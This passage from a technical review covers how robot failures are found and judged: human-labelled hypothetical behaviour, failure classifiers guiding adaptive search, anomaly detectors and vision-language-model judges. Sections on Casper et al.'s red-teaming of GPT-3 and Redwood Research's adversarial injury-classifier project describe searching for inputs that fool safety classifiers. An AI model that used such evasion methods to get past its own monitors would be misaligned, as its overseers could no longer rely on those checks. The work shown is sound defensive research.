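*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, in which people label hypothetical behaviour before the robot meets the situation. The researchers first train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour. A program uses this model to create short sequences of states and actions, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the program uses them to create the next sequences. This repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions.

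The program creates four kinds of sequence:

- Sequences on which the networks disagree, because a label there is likely to change their predictions.
- Sequences that the networks rate as very good, to reveal bad behaviour that they mistake for good.
- Sequences that they rate as very bad, to collect examples of danger.
- Sequences unlike any that the person has already labelled.

For each kind, the program searches for the sequence τ that maximises

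$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where J measures how well the sequence serves its purpose and p is its likelihood under the model of the environment. AST makes a similar trade-off between reaching a failure and keeping the path likely. If λ is too low, people may not understand what they see. If it is too high, the program can't create the unusual situations that would be most informative. In a car-racing game, it was best to allow only sequences that the model considered possible.

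Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, who always gave the correct label. In a simple navigation task, the training runs started far from a trap and the later test started close to it. ReQueST learned to recognise all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The methods that used labels only from real training runs learned to recognise none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed this task so that ordinary training would rarely reach the trap, which makes it a favourable case for ReQueST.

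The apple experiment tested ReQueST with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the model of the environment and 10 hours drawing sketches. In the arena with the open edge, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, counting the contractors' falls while exploring. A tester who already has a simulator could use it in place of the learned model and avoid most of the contractors' work.

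ReQueST can start without known failures. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every unsafe run from the data for the environment model and collected new sketches, the final agent was about as safe as before. But the program can only show people what its model can generate, and a model trained on deliveries without liquids won't generate a spill. The method also depends on people recognising danger when they see it, which Rahtz and colleagues consider reasonable for current tasks but perhaps not for future systems. Since the program chooses the actions, an unsafe sequence isn't evidence that the robot would behave that way. The labels show what people consider dangerous, and the tester still has to search for runs in which the robot does those things.

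### Runs that look safe

A tester can reduce the risk of hidden failures by reviewing runs that seem safe. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), some of whom later worked on the paired-systems method, did this in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*. They first collected failures in simulation, then ran real tests on scenarios they expected to be safe. After each real test, their program updated its predictions and chose another apparently safe scenario, far from those already tested.

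They used 20 real runs of a robot arm pushing a block and 30 of a small racing car, then checked the predictions on 20 random scenarios for each. The reported percentages correspond to correctly predicting 8 of the arm's 9 failures and all 11 of the car's. Simulation alone had predicted 1 of the arm's failures and 4 of the car's. The simulators had left out the limits of the arm's reach and the car's tendency to slip at high speed. These are small samples, and widely spaced tests can still miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of conditions.

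This selection still relies on a definition of failure and a description of each scenario, but choosing some runs in every batch at random requires neither. Suppose 20 of every 100 reviewed runs are chosen at random. If the selection works well, the average time to the first failure rises from 10 minutes to about 12.5. If the selection misses every failure, the random runs will still eventually include one, after at most five times as many reviews as fully random testing would need. Uesato and colleagues suggest an even split between random and selected tests, which limits the loss to a factor of two.

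The random share won't find rare failures quickly. If the selection misses a failure that occurs in one run in 10,000, finding it with 20 random runs per batch will take about 417 hours of reviewing in total. But failures that the written criterion leaves out can be common. In the robot-arm study by Valle and colleagues, 30% of the successful pick-up runs were of low quality, so 20 random successful runs would include about six low-quality ones. Reviewers should see the random and selected runs in mixed order, without knowing which is which, so that they judge both by the same standard. The tester should record which runs were random, because the tester also needs them to estimate how many failures the selection missed.

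## Training a failure classifier and searching with it

A failure classifier is a model trained on reviewers' labels to predict whether a person would call a state or a run a failure. A search can then use its score in place of a written criterion.

### The search-label-retrain loop

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, proposed this approach for language models whose harmful outputs nobody can recognise automatically at the start. They sampled a wide range of outputs, had people label them, trained a classifier on the labels, and then searched for inputs that made the classifier report a failure. For the restaurant robot, the loop would have six steps:

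1. Gather runs. The tester mixes random runs with runs from a search on the written criterion, because random runs alone may contain few dangerous moments.
2. Label them. Reviewers mark the dangerous stretches of each run, which gives every time step a label.
3. Train the classifier and test it on runs that it hasn't seen. The tester has to set aside whole runs, since neighbouring time steps are almost identical and would make the classifier look better than it is.
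4. Search. In the simplest version, E becomes the set of states that score above a threshold, and the miss distance is the amount by which a run's highest score falls short of it.
5. Review. People watch the runs that the search returns, without seeing the scores.
6. Retrain the classifier with the new labels, and search again.

The classifier can only learn from the information the tester gives it. Reviewers may object when the robot approaches a diner from behind, but the classifier can't distinguish these approaches from acceptable ones if its input doesn't include the direction the diner is facing.

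### Dangerous states on a highway

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) used human labels to guide AST. The system under test was a neural network that had learned to drive a car fast on a simulated three-lane highway without colliding. At each step, it chose to change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. The search program used Monte Carlo tree search to choose among the same five actions for each of the eight nearest vehicles.

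Standard AST would need a probability for every combination of these actions. Those probabilities are hard to supply because drivers react to one another and there are 5^8, or about 390,000, combinations per step. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't help either, since it has no obvious meaning for a choice between braking and changing lanes. Du and Driggs-Campbell therefore replaced the likelihood with a measure of how dangerous each state would look to a person.

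The proposed method gathers training runs from random simulation and from adaptive stress testing (AST) with a simple distance-based reward. People then label each state as dangerous or not. The classifier takes as input the car's action, the other vehicles' actions, and the positions and speeds of the five closest vehicles.

The researchers trained the classifier on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. This balancing helps the classifier learn from rare examples, but it changes what a score means. If only 1% of states in ordinary driving are dangerous, a score of 0.9 from a well-calibrated classifier trained on balanced data corresponds to a probability of about 8%. The ranking of the states stays the same, but a tester using the score as a failure criterion should set the threshold on unbalanced data.

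The classifier is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each of its weights instead of a fixed value. The program passes each state through the network several times and gets a slightly different score each time. With μ for the mean of these scores and σ² for their variance, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the state lies in } E \\ -\infty & \text{if the run reaches its time limit outside } E \\ (1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

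Here h(s) is a simple distance measure, and the constant β brings the classifier's score to a similar scale. When the scores vary more, the reward depends less on the classifier and more on the distance.

The sign of h appears to be wrong. Du and Driggs-Campbell define h as the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead in the same lane and add it to the reward, so a larger gap earns more. A failure search should reward smaller gaps, and the general AST reward earlier in their paper subtracts its heuristic. A tester who copies the method should replace h with a quantity that grows as the gap shrinks, such as a fixed maximum distance minus the gap.

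The uncertainty weighting also has a limited effect. It lowers the classifier's weight by at most a quarter, because scores between 0 and 1 have a maximum variance of 0.25, which occurs when half of them are 0 and half are 1. Replacing σ² with 4σ² would let the weight range from 0 to 1.

The researchers compared their reward with one that used only the distance, measuring the share of states in each failure path that broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving-safety model described earlier. In one of the two starting configurations tested, the median share rose from 21% with the distance-only reward to 32% with the new one. In the other, the distribution had several peaks, which also moved towards higher shares. People who labelled the failure paths also found more dangerous states with the new reward, but that was expected because it directly favoured such states.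 The RSS result is better evidence because neither reward used those rules. However, if the program used h with the sign as printed, the distance-only search was favouring large gaps, and the comparison would make the classifier look better than it is.

A third reward needed no human labels. It was high when the driving network estimated that its best action was worth much more than its average action. The results were only slightly better than with the distance reward. This measure marks a state as critical when a car follows another at a safe distance with vehicles on both sides, because any action except holding its speed would be bad. When a crash is already unavoidable, all actions are about equally bad, so the measure is low. The human labels don't have these problems, because people judged the situation as a whole.

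The method still defines failure in advance as a collision, and a run that ends without one gets a reward of minus infinity, however dangerous it looked. The classifier only affects which path to a collision the search returns, so the method can't find other kinds of failure. The reward also leaves out path likelihood, so the search no longer looks for the most likely failure and may return a collision that requires eight drivers to make a very unusual series of moves.

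A tester can address both limits by using the classifier to define E and restoring the log-likelihood as the reward at each step. The search then looks for the most likely path that the classifier flags. But this approach lacks a safeguard that the highway test had, where every failure the search found was at least a real collision.

### Why the search finds the classifier's mistakes

In the three-push example, the robot tips over when the pushes total 3 newtons. Suppose a classifier flags every fall but also flags the path (0.5,0.5,0.5), in which the robot stays upright. The density of this path is 0.0436, about three times that of (1,1,1), the most likely real failure, so a search for the most likely flagged path returns the false alarm.

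Ordinary testing would probably not reveal such an error. Suppose the classifier is wrong only when all three pushes are within 0.05 newtons of 0.5. This happens in about one random run in 23,000, while the robot falls in about one in 24, so the classifier would correctly flag about 950 falls for every false alarm. A test on a thousand random runs would have a 96% chance of finding no error, but the search would still return a false alarm first.

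Random testing encounters the classifier's errors in proportion to their probability, while the search looks for the single flagged path with the highest density. About 61% of random runs have a higher density than (1,1,1), and a false alarm among them would rank above every real failure. The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. If the robot tipped over only at 6 newtons, it would fail in one run in 3,800, and 99.3% of runs would have a higher density than the most likely failure.

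Leaving the likelihood out of the reward doesn't solve this, because the search then returns whatever gets the highest score, which may be a strange state unlike anything in the training data. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this problem in robots that learn from a classifier's score. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise from camera images when a robot arm had completed a task, then rewarded the arm for high scores. With a fixed classifier, the real arm failed every trial of three tasks. The researchers attribute such failures to the learning algorithm, which finds states that the classifier wrongly accepts as successes. A failure search is rewarded in the same way for finding states that the classifier wrongly labels as failures.

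### Remedies for false alarms

Uncertainty weighting helps only when the classifier's scores vary for the states it gets wrong. Suppose the scores for (0.5,0.5,0.5) have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Multiplying the mean by 1 − σ² reduces it only to 0.86. Subtracting two standard deviations reduces it to 0.5, which could rule the path out. But a stricter penalty also rules out real failures of a kind the classifier has rarely seen, which may be the ones the tester most wants to find. Runs with high but uncertain scores should therefore go to reviewers instead of being discarded.

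Neither formula helps when the classifier is consistently wrong, for example because of mistakes in the labels. If reviewers wrongly flag one normal run in 100, a thousand labelled runs will contain about ten false failures. A network that fits these labels closely may flag similar runs with little variation in its scores.

An ensemble is a group of classifiers, usually trained separately on the same data. In practice, their errors aren't independent, because the classifiers share labels and gaps in their data. If the errors were independent, and each of five classifiers had a 1% chance of flagging a particular harmless run, the chance of all five flagging it would be 1 in 10 billion.

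Casper and colleagues found an error shared by five classifiers when they searched for prompts that made the language model GPT-3 produce false statements. They had trained the classifiers on an existing dataset of true and false claims. The search raised the share of GPT-3's outputs that the classifiers flagged as false from 61% to 95%, but these outputs had no apparent tendency to be false. Most were toxic or violent text that made no claim. None of the classifiers had learned to handle such text, because the training data contained only claims.

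The researchers then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither, and trained five new classifiers on those labels. This time the search led to statements about American politics, including topics common in misinformation. The classifiers flagged 74% of them as false, compared with 30% of ordinary outputs. The 74% comes from the same classifiers that guided the search, so it doesn't measure how many of the statements were actually false. Casper and colleagues consider the "neither" label essential, but it wasn't enough by itself. When ChatGPT, rather than people, assigned the same three labels to the same statements, the search again found outputs that fooled the classifiers.

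A robot tester needs a similar third label for runs in which the simulator breaks down, such as when a bowl sinks through a table. Otherwise reviewers have to label these runs as failures or normal behaviour, and either label would mislead the classifier.

Having a person review new states and then retraining the classifier has the best evidence from robots. Singh and colleagues regularly asked a person to label the state the classifier had scored highest since the last request, then retrained it. They first tried asking about the states the classifier was least certain about, but this worked less well. False alarms have high scores by definition, so checking high-scoring states finds them more directly.

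The researchers combined this with a second remedy, which treated all states that the arm visited as examples of non-success during training. The table gives the success rates on the real arm, each from 10 trials:

| Training of the classifier | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the arm started learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
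| New human labels | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Visited states as non-successes | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full method needed only 25 to 75 new labels per task, plus 80 images of successful outcomes. New labels alone weren't reliable, since the arm never succeeded at the book task with them. The second remedy is also risky in a failure search because it would treat every run the search returns as harmless, including real failures that nobody has reviewed yet. This could train the classifier to ignore those failures.

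In the three-push example, a reviewer would reject (0.5,0.5,0.5), and the retrained classifier should stop flagging it. The next search would return the most likely path that the classifier still flags. If 40 separate false alarms are more likely than the first real failure, and each round corrects one, the tester needs 40 rounds to correct them. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take only 20 minutes, but the tester also has to run 40 searches. Reviewing ten different flagged runs per round could cut the searches to four, provided that retraining doesn't create new errors.

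This works only if the search returns varied runs. Casper and colleagues rewarded their program for producing varied prompts. When they removed this reward, 61 of 100 prompts were identical. The reward that Corso and colleagues used to find different types of car crash could serve the same purpose for a robot.

### Hunting for failures that the classifier misses

Reviewing the runs that a search returns corrects false alarms but rarely reveals missed failures. The random reviews described in the previous section will eventually catch common misses. To find rarer ones, people can look specifically for failures that the classifier misses.

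In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this with a language model that continued short stories. They defined a failure as a sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character, and trained a classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote examples that described an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. The researchers added these examples and automatic paraphrases of them to the training data, and retrained the classifier. In the last stage, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words most affecting the score and suggested replacements to lower it.

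Retraining made new misses harder to find. The average time to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But retraining didn't visibly improve performance on ordinary examples. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set, and with so few misses the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the miss rate. The researchers achieved this low miss rate by setting the threshold so low that the classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

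Later in 2022, Redwood Research, which ran the project, conceded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the training hadn't reduced the random failure rate and that the first announcement had been too positive. A team member using the same tool had found a blatant miss in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave a 0.1% probability of injury to an example in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly.

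Redwood Research offers several explanations. It told contractors to get the lowest possible score while still describing an injury, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. Many also repeated a few simple tricks, because the researchers updated the classifier only once during the last stage. The classifier may then have learned to recognise those tricks without getting better at recognising injuries. It was also a small model and failed to learn many of the examples the contractors found. Redwood recommends asking people for the most blatant misses and retraining after each of many small batches. It calls this advice informed speculation. Its next step was to study simpler tasks that a computer could check.

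A robot tester can follow the same advice with little effort. Reviewers would change the disturbances in a simulated run until the robot does something clearly unacceptable that the classifier still passes. The tester should reward them for how bad the behaviour is, not for how low the classifier scores it. The time they need to find a miss measures how well the classifier resists that kind of attack, but not how often it misses failures in ordinary use.

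### Monitors trained on a handful of failures

Ziegler and colleagues had thousands of examples of failures, while a robot tester may have only a dozen. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tests how well monitors built from so few failures can warn that a vision-language-action model is about to fail. On a real robot arm, the model failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups.

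The monitors use the model's internal activity. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns without labels to split this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A program names a feature after an event, such as the hand closing, if the feature is active almost only when that event is happening or about to happen. A simple statistical model then learns from successful and failed attempts how the named features behave before a failure. It has far fewer values to fit than a network that learns directly from camera images, which should help when there are few failures to learn from. Each alarm lists the features that contributed most to it, so a reviewer can check those first.

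The researchers tested each attempt with a monitor trained on all the others. For the stove task, their best monitor caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. For the cups, the best one caught 8 of 14. Each monitor also raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. These results are encouraging for so few examples, but they are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 94% for the share of stove failures caught, and less than 1% to 53% for the false alarm rate. Ahmed and colleagues also chose these monitors as the best of several, which probably makes them look somewhat better than they are. Their standard monitor's results on both tasks were statistically compatible with chance.

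The monitor for the cups caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup, but none of the four that failed on the first. A tester therefore needs to check the detection rate for each type of failure separately, because an overall rate can hide a type that the monitor always misses.

More failures might not have helped much. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the robot monitors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts, using more attempts didn't improve the results. Monitors trained in simulation on equally few failures worked much better. The researchers attribute the difference to the length of the recordings. The operator stopped the real arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65% in simulation. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by shortening the simulated failures to two seconds.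 A tester who works in simulation can avoid the problem by continuing to record after a failure, even if the run already counts as failed in the search.

Ahmed and colleagues used their monitors to watch the robot, not to guide a search. If a monitor wrongly flags one successful attempt in eight, a search for runs it is likely to flag would easily find false alarms, so the tester would still need to review the results and retrain the monitor. The method requires access to the robot's internal activity, which a tester of a black-box system doesn't have. It also needs some failed attempts to learn from, unlike detectors that learn only from normal runs.

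## Using anomaly detectors and vision-language models as judges

An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like and flags runs that differ from them. It needs no examples of failure, so a tester can use it when failures are hard to define or have never occurred. Driggs-Campbell, who co-developed the highway method described in the previous section, proposes using anomaly detection in place of a failure criterion in unstructured settings. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video along with text and produces text, may need no training on the robot's runs. The tester can show it a video of a delivery and ask whether the delivery went well.

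### Scoring runs by how unusual they are

Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, which are nearly all successes. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns from successful runs alone to detect when a robot arm is failing. It scores each moment of a run and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The researchers compared several scores. The most consistent, called logpZO, uses a neural network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a normal distribution. An observation combines features of the camera images with the state of the robot. If the network turns an observation into the noise vector Z, the density of that noise is

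$$p(Z) = C\,e^{-\lVert Z\rVert^2/2},$$

where C is a constant. The score is the squared length of Z, so it is high when the noise is improbable, which suggests that the observation is unlike those in the successful runs. Another score comes from training one network to copy the outputs of a second, random network on successful runs. The copying error tends to grow when the input is unfamiliar.

FAIL-Detect sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. In the simplest version, the tester records the highest score in each of N successful runs and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th value. Another successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of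 the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, for any distribution of scores.

The threshold in FAIL-Detect also varies over time, because some stages of a task produce higher scores than others. At time t, it equals the average score of successful runs at that time plus a margin. The guarantee still covers the whole run, but it limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

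Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square onto a peg, and on two tasks in which a real two-armed robot handled towels. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. Guessing would give 50%. FAIL-Detect reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. However, these averages use the best-performing score for each test, and a tester must choose a score before knowing which will work best.

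Even a detector that catches 76% of failures and passes 76% of successes would leave reviewers with a lot of work. It would raise six false alarms for every failure it catches if one run in 20 is a failure, and more than 3,000 if one run in 10,000 is.

The alarms can still help reviewers find the right moment in a run. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the score jumped when the square slipped from the gripper or when two arms dropped a hammer between them. But they also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. In the restaurant, such a detector might flag a dropped bowl but not spilt soup.

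### Unusual runs that succeed and familiar runs that fail

In the three-push example, an anomaly detector that flags any push of at least 2.5 newtons would miss the most likely fall, (1,1,1), because each of its pushes is ordinary. A search for the most likely flagged run would return a single push of 2.5 newtons, which leaves the robot standing.

The same problem occurs on real robots. Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions of the towel tasks, for example by using a green towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones. Most detectors performed worse with thresholds set from ordinary runs, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds set from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs and decide that they succeeded. That is impractical in a failure search, which can create new conditions in every run.

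Some of these alarms may have been justified. Xu and colleagues note that the successful runs under new conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. An anomaly detector could help find the low-quality successes that Valle and colleagues identified, although this experiment didn't test that.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives a clearer example of false alarms. Two simulated mobile robots had to close a box whose dimensions differed from those in their training data. They succeeded in 41% of the runs, but three detectors flagged every one of these successes. The detectors compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs.

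Agia's own detector, STAC, ignores how familiar the scene looks and measures whether the robot's successive plans agree. At each decision, the robot's software predicts a sequence of actions, carries out the first few, and then predicts a new sequence. The two sequences overlap in time. Because the software can produce different plans for the same situation, STAC samples many plans at each decision and compares their distributions. Its score after j decisions is

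$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(\bar{\pi}_i, \tilde{\pi}_{i+1}),$$

where D is a statistical distance, π̄_i is the distribution of the overlapping actions as predicted at decision i, and π̃_{i+1} is the distribution for the same moments as predicted at the next decision. STAC raises an alarm when the sum exceeds the 95th percentile of the sums from successful runs. On the box task, including runs with ordinary boxes, it caught 99% of the failures and passed 94% of the successes.

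STAC works well when a robot fails erratically, for instance by switching back and forth between two ways around an obstacle. But a robot can also consistently carry out a wrong plan, such as putting an object in the wrong place. STAC caught only 44% of the failures in tests where most were of this kind.

Agia therefore combined STAC with a VLM in a system called Sentinel, which raises an alarm if either detects a failure. The VLM receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. In the tests where STAC had caught 44% of failures, Sentinel caught 93%, while the false alarm rate rose by 7%. GPT-4o needed the video to recognize successes in the box task. It reported a failure in every run when given a single image, but correctly identified 91% of the successful runs when given the video.

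On a real robot that had to push a chair into place, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 successes. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 69%. STAC needs access to the actions the robot's software predicts, so it can't test a black box, while the VLM needs only video and a task description.

### Filtering out harmless anomalies

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a system that raises an alarm only if an anomaly detector flags an image and a VLM then confirms that the anomaly is a failure. This should produce fewer false alarms than the detector alone, whereas Sentinel's rule misses fewer failures than either of its parts.

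FIDeL divides each camera image into patches. It stores each patch's average features at each stage of the task in the demonstrations, along with how much those features usually vary. It then compares a new image with every stored stage, matching the new patches to the stored ones so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It takes the anomaly score from the stage with the smallest total mismatch, so a robot doesn't trigger an alarm just for working slowly. Conformal prediction sets a limit for each patch and stage, and the system flags the image if too many patches exceed their limits.

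For each flagged image, the VLM receives a description of the task, the current image, an image of the same stage in a normal run, and a map of the differences between the two images. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure. For example, if a customer walks past in the background, the map will highlight the customer, but the VLM should classify this as harmless so that the robot can carry on.

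Rolland and colleagues built BotFails, a benchmark of recordings in which people remotely operate a robot arm in ten tasks, such as pouring coffee and sorting screws. The recordings contain harmless anomalies, such as someone walking by, and failures, such as a spilt cup. FIDeL's failure-detection accuracy was 17.38% (probably meaning percentage points) higher than that of existing methods.

This is good evidence that a VLM can remove some harmless anomalies, but the benchmark suits the method because Rolland and colleagues designed it to include the harmless anomalies that FIDeL is meant to filter out. A person produced the failures, so they may not resemble those of a robot acting alone. FIDeL's anomaly scores were also weak. On BotFails, the chance that an anomalous image scored higher than a normal one was 70.5% with FIDeL and 65.2% with logpZO.

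A second test used an autonomous soldering robot. When the researchers counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal images that the anomaly detector passed fell by 23%. With the VLM filter, FIDeL caught 85.8% of the images that showed failures and passed 74.8% of the others. The filter discarded a small number of real failures.

These figures are for single images, and a run contains many. If the errors were independent, a normal run of ten images would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. The real rate is probably lower because errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together, but a tester who judges whole runs should still require several alarms in a row before flagging one.

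The filter also cannot catch failures that look familiar, because the VLM only receives images that the anomaly detector has flagged. If the restaurant robot serves the soup neatly at the wrong table, every image may look like part of a normal delivery. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness with sequences. FIDeL compares single moments, so it can miss a robot that presses the right buttons in the wrong order.

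### Asking a VLM to judge the whole video

A VLM that watches every run could catch some of these familiar-looking failures. Saurabh and colleagues tested this in VISOR, using simulated robot-arm videos that Valle and colleagues had collected and rated. They selected 1,032 videos across four tasks, half failures and half successes, with the successes split equally between high, medium and low quality. The prompt included the robot's instruction, such as "Pick up the Orange", and asked whether the robot had succeeded. It contained no example videos because adding them increased the input from about 7,000 to 64,000 tokens.

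In a small preliminary trial, four open-source models labeled every video a success, so the main experiment used only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each run ten times.

Saurabh and colleagues report precision and recall, apparently with success as the positive class. Precision is then the share of videos called successful that really were, and recall is the share of successful videos that the model recognised. A tester looking for failures also needs to know how many failures the model caught. Because each task had equal numbers of successes and failures, this follows from the other two:

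$$\text{share of failures caught} = 1 - \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The table gives the reported precision and recall for each task, with the share of failures caught calculated from them:

| Task | Model | Precision | Recall | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | GPT-4.1 | 0.844 | 0.251 | 95% |
| Move one object near another | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.561 | 0.730 | 43% |
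| Pick up an object | GPT-4.1 | 0.775 | 0.541 | 84% |
| Pick up an object | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.609 | 0.836 | 46% |
| Put an object in another | GPT-4.1 | 0.980 | 0.739 | 98% |
| Put an object in another | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 0.651 | 82% |
| Put an object on another | GPT-4.1 | 0.959 | 0.746 | 97% |
| Put an object on another | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.674 | 0.869 | 58% |

GPT-4.1 caught most of the failures but also labeled as failures about a quarter of the successful runs in the last two tasks and three-quarters of them in the first. Gemini missed more than half of the failures in two tasks. Over all the videos, GPT-4.1 was right about 72% of the time and Gemini about 66%.

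In practice, failures are rarer than in this balanced set, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. If one run in 20 failed, GPT-4.1 would raise about five false alarms for every failure it caught, even on its best task, putting one object in another.

Saurabh and colleagues suggest combining Gemini and GPT-4.1, for example by voting. But a tester who requires both models to report a failure will miss every failure that Gemini misses, and one who accepts a report from either model will get all of GPT-4.1's false alarms.

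The models often wrongly passed runs in which the robot almost placed the object correctly, performed the motions without completing the task, or handled the wrong object, such as a can of Coca-Cola instead of Pepsi. For a restaurant robot, the last error would mean serving the wrong dish.

The models did even worse at rating the quality of a run. Their classifications matched the engineers' at most 48% of the time, although the prompt included the guidelines the engineers had used. They missed hesitation, unstable grips and slight collisions, and sometimes judged a run only by its final state. Testers can't yet rely on these models to find poor runs that pass the written criterion.

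If a model's confidence were a reliable guide to its accuracy, a person could review just the videos on which its confidence was low. Saurabh and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers. When judging success or failure, GPT-4.1 gave its preferred answer an average probability of 98% to 99%, depending on the task, and Gemini gave more than 99.9%. Both models were wrong about three times in ten, so they were far too confident.

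The rank correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error was also weak. For GPT-4.1 it was about 0.22 when the robot picked up an object, 0.17 when it put one object on another, and close to zero for the other two tasks. For Gemini it was 0.31 when the robot put one object in another and below 0.1 otherwise. Low uncertainty is therefore not a good reason to skip human review.

The main attractions of a VLM are its speed and low cost. Each verdict took about 7 seconds and cost about 3 US cents. At that rate, judging 10,000 runs would take 19 hours and cost $300, while a person would need about a month of work. Newer models may judge more accurately than the two 2025 models that VISOR tested. VISOR used only simulated videos, which lack the blur and sensor noise of real recordings.

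### A judge trained on human scores

Training a VLM on human verdicts may make it more accurate. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM to give scores from 0 to 3 and compared its scores with people's on more than 5,000 videos. The scores matched for 87.80% of the videos. The weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large differences more, was 0.7349.

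This looks much better than VISOR's results, but the two judges answered different questions. The videos came from world models, which are video generators that predict what a robot's cameras would see after each action. The scores measure how well a generated video reproduces the real run:

| Score | Same outcome as the real run? | Quality of the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Good |
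| 2 | Yes | Flawed |
| 1 | No | Stable |
| 0 | No | Poor |

A video of the robot dropping a cup gets a 3 if the real robot dropped it in the same way, but at most a 1 if the real robot succeeded. This evaluator judged the simulator, whereas VISOR judged the robot, so the 87.80% doesn't measure how often the evaluator can recognise a robot's failure.

The test conditions also differed. Ma and colleagues trained their evaluator on scored videos, while VISOR's models had no examples. VISOR's videos were half successes and half failures, which matters because agreement depends heavily on how common each score is. If 80% of videos had the same score, a judge that always gave that score would agree with people 80% of the time. The kappa shows that the evaluator did better than such a judge, but it can't be converted into the precision or recall used to measure VISOR.

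Ma and colleagues also report that 99.16% of the scores were within one level of the human score. But even a one-level error can matter, because the difference between 1 and 2 is whether the video shows the right outcome. About 11% of the scores were off by exactly one level, and some of these errors may have been between 1 and 2.

### When the simulator is a video model

A tester may use a video world model as the simulator because it can show liquids, cloth and people without anyone having to model their physics, but this makes failures harder to judge. If a cup disappears from the robot's gripper, the robot may have dropped it, or the model may have failed to keep drawing it. The tester could look up the cup's position in an ordinary simulator, but a video model keeps no such record, so the judge has to decide from the images.

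These errors grow during a run because each generated segment becomes the starting point for the next. Ma and colleagues generated 40-second videos and compared them with real ones. Over time, some models shifted the viewpoint, changed the identity of objects or produced meaningless images. Adding a memory of earlier images greatly reduced the errors, but FVD, a standard measure of the difference from real video, still rose from 35 in the first 8 seconds to 98 in the last 8. A restaurant delivery lasts longer than 40 seconds, so a failure generated near its end would be especially doubtful.

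A video model can also change the robot it depicts. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (Alzayer, Huang et al., 2026) compares ways of specifying a robot's motion to a video model. Models that received only a drawing of the robot's skeleton or of its gripper's position worked well with the type of robot in their training data. When the robot had an unfamiliar gripper, they tended to replace it with the familiar one, and they deformed a two-armed robot. A failure in such a video is weak evidence about the robot under test, because the video shows a different robot.

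Alzayer and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model moving images of the robot itself. Compared with using the skeleton, this raised PSNR, a measure of similarity to the original video, from 19.6 to 22.9 decibels on the two-armed robot, but only from 22.7 to 23.7 on the familiar robot.

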